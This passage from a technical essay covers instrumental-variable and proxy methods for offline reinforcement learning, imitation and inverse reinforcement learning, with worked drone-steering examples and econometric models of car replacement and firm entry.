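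Work on offline reinforcement learning, which learns to earn reward from recorded decisions, usually needs instruments that move the action. Chapter 4 of *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* considers single decisions with a context $C$, an action $A$, a reward $R$ and a recorded instrument $Z$. It estimates a function $f_0$ that satisfies

$$E[R - f_0(C, A) \mid Z, C] = 0,$$

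then chooses the action with the highest $f_0$ in each context. The hidden noise may still depend on the context, which shifts $f_0$ by the same amount for every action and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The people who made the recorded decisions need not have been good at them, but the log must contain the rewards. Imitation makes the opposite demands.

Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to sequences of decisions. Their motivating problem is deciding which births should take place at a hospital with high-level neonatal intensive care, using about 180,000 records of mothers in Pennsylvania. The instrument is the extra travel time to such a hospital compared with a lower-level one. It affects where a mother gives birth but should not otherwise affect the baby's health.

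Their model is

$$x_{h+1} = F(x_h, a_h) + e_h,$$

where the hidden noise $e_h$ also influences the action $a_h$. They use a two-player game like ResiduIL's to estimate the dynamics $F$, then compute the best policy for a known reward. Like the control engineers, they estimate the plant. To someone imitating the recorded choices, travel time would be one of the reasons for the choice and therefore an input to the policy.

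As printed, Liao and colleagues' restriction conditions only on the instrument, which may not be enough. If the instrument is drawn afresh at every step, it carries no information about the current state, so in the linear model $x_{h+1} = m + \alpha x_h + \beta a_h + e_h$ the restriction determines $\beta$ but cannot separate $\alpha$ from the intercept $m$. Their rank assumption formally excludes this case. Conditioning on the current state as well would solve the problem, because the noise in their model is independent from step to step.

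That independence also means their main model does not cover a lasting wind. For noise that stays constant throughout a run, they suggest subtracting one step's equation from the next, which cancels the noise. Their bound on the data needed also depends on the instrument's strength, and halving their measure of that strength multiplies the bound by 16. This is a guarantee for their algorithm, and they note that the best possible estimators depend less steeply on a related measure of strength.

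### Proxies for the hidden variable

Bo and Ghassami identify the policy without an instrument, using the two proxies mentioned earlier, a noisy measurement and the previous state. They call their method CausIL, which is also the name of the code that Swamy and colleagues released for their 2022 paper. The previous state must be independent of the hidden disturbance to serve as an instrument, but must depend on it to serve as a proxy.

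A cheap wind sensor shows how this can help in the one-dimensional example. Its reading is $m_t = v_t + \text{error}$, where $v_t$ is the slow wind and the error is independent of everything else, with half the wind's variance. Without pushes, cloning on the position alone gives a gain of −0.07, and adding the reading as an ordinary input improves this to about −0.27. The regression still can't remove all of the wind's influence because of the sensor's error.

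The proxy method instead looks for coefficients that make

$$a_t - \theta\,s_t - \gamma\,m_t$$

uncorrelated with both the current and the previous position. With $\theta = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, only the sensor's error remains, and it is unrelated to either position. No other pair of coefficients works in this example. The reading averages zero, so averaging over it leaves the intended policy, $-0.5\,s_t$. Bo and Ghassami replace the straight line with a general function of the measurement and the state, which they call a *bridge function*, and average it over the distribution of the measurement in the same way.

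The sensor's error must be independent of the drone's position. This condition would fail if, for example, the drone's motion disturbed the reading. The two proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden variable. If the hidden variable has $k$ possible values, each proxy needs at least $k$ values, and a rank condition must hold.

Bo and Ghassami tested the method in simulations and on vital signs from intensive care patients. The hospital data did not include the clinicians' interventions, so the researchers simulated a clinician who chose among three levels of support, with a blood lactate measurement as the hidden variable. Their method had lower error than cloning when the patients or the measurement quality changed between training and testing. They compared it only with cloning, so the experiments do not show whether proxies or instruments would do better on the same recordings.

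## Does recovering the expert's policy also recover the reward?

An imitator with the intended policy can fly the expert's drone, but flying a heavier one well would require knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the recorded behavior would be the best choice. A learner with that reward can then work out how to behave in situations the recordings don't cover.

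Inferring a reward from recordings takes two steps. The first is to estimate the expert's intended policy from the recorded actions. Persistent noise distorts this estimate, and an instrument can help correct it. The second is to infer a reward from the policy. Many rewards make the same policy optimal, so even a perfect estimate of the policy doesn't determine which reward is the expert's.

### The cost that makes a gain optimal

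Suppose that the expert in the one-dimensional example keeps the total of $q s_t^2 + r a_t^2$ over a flight as low as possible, where $q$ is the price of being off the line and $r$ the price of steering. Leave out the wind for the moment. An expert who removes a fraction $K$ of the distance at each step leaves $1-K$ of it, so a flight that starts 1 metre out costs

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}(q + rK^2)(1-K)^{2t} = \frac{q + rK^2}{1-(1-K)^2}.$$

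Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

The expert's $K$ of 0.5 implies a ratio of 0.5. The clone's 0.25 implies about 0.083, so the expert seems to care only one sixth as much about staying on the line as they really do. The distortion is larger for better pilots, even though cloning halves every gain in this system:

| Expert's $K$ | True $q/r$ | $q/r$ inferred from the clone | Understated by a factor of |
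|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0026 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.27 | 12 |

The same formula magnifies sampling error. With 100 flights and the previous position as the instrument, the Anderson–Rubin set for the gain ran from −0.71 to −0.33, which corresponds to values of $q/r$ from about 1.7 down to 0.16. The two experts whose logs were identical in the slow wind had gains of −0.5 and −0.2, and their values of $q/r$ differ tenfold.

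The bias matters when someone uses the reward. If a load halves the drone's response to every action, the best gain for the true ratio is about −0.59, because the expert steers harder to make up for part of the lost response. A planner using the clone's ratio would compute a gain of about −0.27.

### What the expert believed about the wind

The formula still holds when the wind's pushes are independent from one step to the next, because such wind doesn't change which gain is optimal. To apply it to the recordings, we have to assume that the expert *plans* as if the noise were independent over time, although it isn't. That assumption fits an expert who responds only to the current position. An expert who knew that gusts last would also look at earlier positions to judge how much of the latest gust was still blowing.

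The expert may instead have found the gain that works best in the wind by trial and error, without reasoning about the wind. With the two-shock disturbance, the state variance is $2/K$, so the average cost per step is $2(q + rK^2)/K$ if the expert counts only the intended steering as effort. The best gain then satisfies $q/r = K^2$, so a gain of −0.5 implies a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the executed action counts as effort, no positive $q$ fits, because the variance of the executed action is 2 whatever the gain and a stronger correction would always lower the average cost, up to the limit of stability. A wrong guess about the expert's beliefs can therefore lead to the wrong reward even when the policy is recovered without error.

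### Different rewards, identical flights

Even when the expert's beliefs are known, the gain determines only the ratio of $q$ to $r$, because doubling both changes no decision. The ratio also depends on the discount factor. For example, an expert who gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before has a gain of −0.5 when $q/r$ is about 0.61.

The form of the cost is open too. Let $q = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, and add $s_{t+1}^2 - s_t^2$ to the cost of each step. Over a whole flight these additions cancel except for the first and last positions, so they favor no policy over another as long as the drone ends up on its line. In still air the new cost per step is

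$$0.5\,s_t^2 + a_t^2 + (2 s_t a_t + a_t^2) = 2\,(a_t + 0.5\,s_t)^2.$$

This is the cost function of an expert who wants to steer by half the distance and does not care where the drone is, yet both experts fly identically. Ng, Harada and Russell described such changes to a reward in 1999, and their result holds for any function of the state, not just $s^2$.

A change of environment can distinguish the two experts. Under the load, the expert who cares about the line changes their gain to −0.59, while the one who cares about the steering rule stays at −0.5. We saw earlier that loads can't be used to identify the *policy* if the pilot steers harder under them, but that same adjustment reveals the reward. If the cost contains only $s^2$, $a^2$ and their product, the gains with and without the load, together with the discount factor, determine it up to scale.

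### Payoffs from market choices

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of decisions since the 1980s, usually with a two-step method that Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993. The method first estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, then searches for payoffs that would explain those choices. The first step amounts to behavioral cloning, and Berry and Compiani (2019) point out in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models* that it too goes wrong when unobserved shocks persist.

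*Linear IV regression estimators for structural dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) uses instruments when the data omit or mismeasure part of the state. That part must belong to the market as a whole, so that no individual's choice affects how it evolves. The estimators use *Euler equations*, which compare acting now with acting a period later.

An invented case shows how such an equation turns a planning problem into a linear regression. Car owners decide each year whether to replace their car. Let $p_t(k)$ be the share of owners of $k$-year-old cars who replace them in year $t$, $x_t$ the price of a new car, $\xi_t$ an unrecorded market condition such as easy credit, and $\beta$ the discount factor. If owners' personal tastes are independent and follow the distribution behind logistic regression, then

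$$\ln\frac{p_t(5)}{1-p_t(5)} - \beta\,\ln\frac{p_{t+1}(6)}{p_{t+1}(1)} = \theta_0 - \theta_1 x_t + \xi_t + e_{t+1}.$$

The right side is the immediate payoff from replacing a five-year-old car instead of keeping it, plus a forecasting error $e_{t+1}$. The second term on the left removes the value of starting next year with the newer car. An owner who replaces the car next year will have a new one whatever they did this year, so the two futures are the same from then on. We can therefore infer how much better it is to start next year with the newer car from how much more often people replace six-year-old cars than one-year-old ones.

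Suppose that $\beta = 0.9$, that owners replace 20 per cent of five-year-old cars this year, and that next year they replace 25 per cent of six-year-old cars and 2 per cent of one-year-old cars. The left side is then $-1.39 - 2.27$, or about −3.66. Apart from the forecasting error, replacing the car lowers an owner's payoff this year by 3.66 units, where the unit is set by the spread of personal tastes.

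Easy credit raises both demand for cars and their price, so ordinary regression would understate how much owners dislike high prices. The price of steel could be an instrument if it affects car prices but not credit. Owners must also know the steel price when they decide, or it might predict their forecasting errors. Easy credit can last for years without harming the estimate, because one owner's decision to buy a car doesn't affect credit.

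Berry and Compiani describe this approach as computationally light and robust to serial correlation, and note that it gives single values for the payoff parameters. They add that it does not identify the joint distribution of the unobserved conditions over time, so it can't be used to estimate policy effects that depend on that distribution.

### Plants that enter and leave

In Berry and Compiani's own model, the decision-maker's past choices determine its state. A firm decides each year whether to operate in a town. If it operates, it earns a profit minus a persistent cost $\varepsilon_t$, which equals $\rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$ plus a fresh shock. A firm that was out last year also pays a one-off cost $\gamma$ to enter. Let $u_t$ be the rank of this year's cost $\varepsilon_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the policy, an established firm stays if $u_t$ is below a cutoff $\tau(1)$, and an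 outsider enters if $u_t$ is below a lower cutoff $\tau(0)$.

Firms already in the market tend to have had low costs last year and probably still do, so the share that stays is higher than $\tau(1)$. The instrument is something that influenced past entry but doesn't matter for today's decision, such as the town's population long ago.

The cutoffs usually have a range instead of a single value, for the same reason as in the earlier example with drivers who brake or don't. Suppose these are the shares among towns that were large or small a generation ago:

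| | Once-large towns | Once-small towns |
|---|---|---|
| Plant last year and this year | 74% | 29% |
| Plant last year, none now | 6% | 1% |
| New plant this year | 3% | 5% |
| None in either year | 17% | 65% |

Every town that now has a plant has a cost rank below $\tau(1)$, so $\tau(1)$ must be at least 0.77 in the once-large towns. The 6 per cent of those towns whose plants closed have ranks above it, so it is at most 0.94. The same reasoning for the once-small towns gives a $\tau(0)$ between 0.05 and 0.34. Since the ranks have the same distribution in both groups, these limits apply to all towns. If the two groups are equally common and the log does not record which group each town belongs to, the ranges widen to about 0.56 to 0.97 for $\tau(1)$ and 0.04 to 0.56 for $\tau(0)$. The Hotz–Miller method would take 0.94 for $\tau(1)$ and 0.09 for $\tau(0)$ directly from the pooled table.

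Learning anything about $\rho$ requires at least two years of decisions. If $\rho = 1$, a firm's cost never changes, so a firm that found it worth entering would also find it worth staying. A few firms that enter one year and leave the next are enough to rule out $\rho = 1$.

The second step takes each combination of profit, entry cost and $\rho$, computes the best policy, and keeps the combination if the policy's cutoffs are consistent with the data. *Empirical Models of Industry Dynamics with Endogenous Market Structure* (Berry and Compiani, 2021) describes a faster version that solves for the profit parameters by simulating firms' futures.

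Berry and Compiani simulated 50,000 markets with a true $\rho$ of 0.75, raising the yearly fixed cost and lowering the entry cost by half as much. After five years, there were 0.12 fewer firms per market. Their method estimated a fall of 0.10 to 0.29 with a weaker instrument and 0.11 to 0.17 with a stronger one. The method that assumes independent shocks estimated falls of 0.37 and 0.32, respectively.

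They also applied the method to ready-mix concrete plants in 428 isolated American markets from 1994 to 2005, with data that Collard-Wexler had used in *Mergers and Sunk Costs*. Entry costs matter in this industry because, as he explains, they create a gap between the demand that attracts a given number of plants and the lower demand that keeps them open. The instrument is the growth of household income in the county between 1969 and 1989. In the 2019 draft, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are:

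| | Persistent shocks, with instrument | Independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost $\gamma$ | 2.55 to 2.73 | 1.44 to 1.46 |
| Yearly fixed cost | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.038 to 0.043 |
| Persistence $\rho$ | 0.65 to 0.76 | Set to zero |
| Extra firms per market five years after an entry subsidy | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.34 to 0.38 |

The model without persistence gives a lower estimate of the entry cost, even though the entry cost in that model has to account for everything that keeps plants where they are. The likely reason is the planning step. If 70 per cent of a good year's advantage carries over to the next and the firm discounts by 0.95, an advantage of 1 today is worth about 3 in total to a firm that stays. Only a high entry cost explains why outsiders with such prospects don't enter. Persistence therefore affects the inferred payoffs through both the estimated policy and the firm's expectations.

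The instrument may be correlated with the current noise, as a past state can be when the wind changes slowly. A good road may have made a town rich in the 1970s and may still lower a plant's costs today. Berry and Compiani assume that construction employment captures any such lasting advantage, and they present the application as a deliberately simple illustration.

### When the decision-maker sees the persistent variable

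The firm knows its cost and responds to it, so the cost resembles the confounder that the expert observes in Shao and colleagues' model, not the gust that disturbs the drone pilot's action. An economist can use the distribution of costs to predict how many firms a subsidy would attract, but an imitator running one plant would need to know that plant's cost.

The difference does little harm in the linear example. Suppose the slow wind moves the drone directly, and the pilot sees its strength $d_t$ and knows that 80 per cent of it will remain at the next step. The best policy for $q/r = 0.5$ is then about $-0.5\,s_t - 0.83\,d_t$. The response to position is the same as without wind, so using a recorded push as an instrument still gives −0.5 and the right ratio. The response to the wind also depends on how long the pilot expects it to last, since a pilot who expected it to vanish after one step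 would use a coefficient of −0.5 for the wind too. A decision to enter or stay out does not split into separate terms like these, which is one reason the entry model gives only ranges.

### Fixing the remaining freedom

Both economic methods set the discount factor in advance and measure payoffs relative to a baseline. In the car example, the payoff from replacing a car does not depend on the old car's age, which rules out a trade-in value. In the entry model, a firm that is out of the market earns zero, and so does one that has just left.

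As with the drone's cost, alternatives to that last choice can produce the same behavior. Suppose that each entrant pays an extra 0.95, receives 0.05 for every further year it stays, and gets 1 back when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.95, these payments have a total present value of zero no matter when the firm leaves, so they change no decision. An entry cost of 1.5 with no resale value therefore leads to the same behavior as an entry cost of 2.45 with a resale value of 1 and a slightly lower fixed cost. The two versions give the same prediction for a subsidy of a fixed amount, but different predictions for a subsidy that covers a tenth of the entry cost, because that subsidy is 0.15 in the first version and 0.245 in the second.

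Data from towns of different sizes would not show which reward is correct, since the payments cancel in all of them. As with the loaded drone, a change in what an action leads to would help. If floods began to destroy plants, an owner who had counted on the resale value would lose it and become more reluctant to enter than one who had never expected to get anything back.
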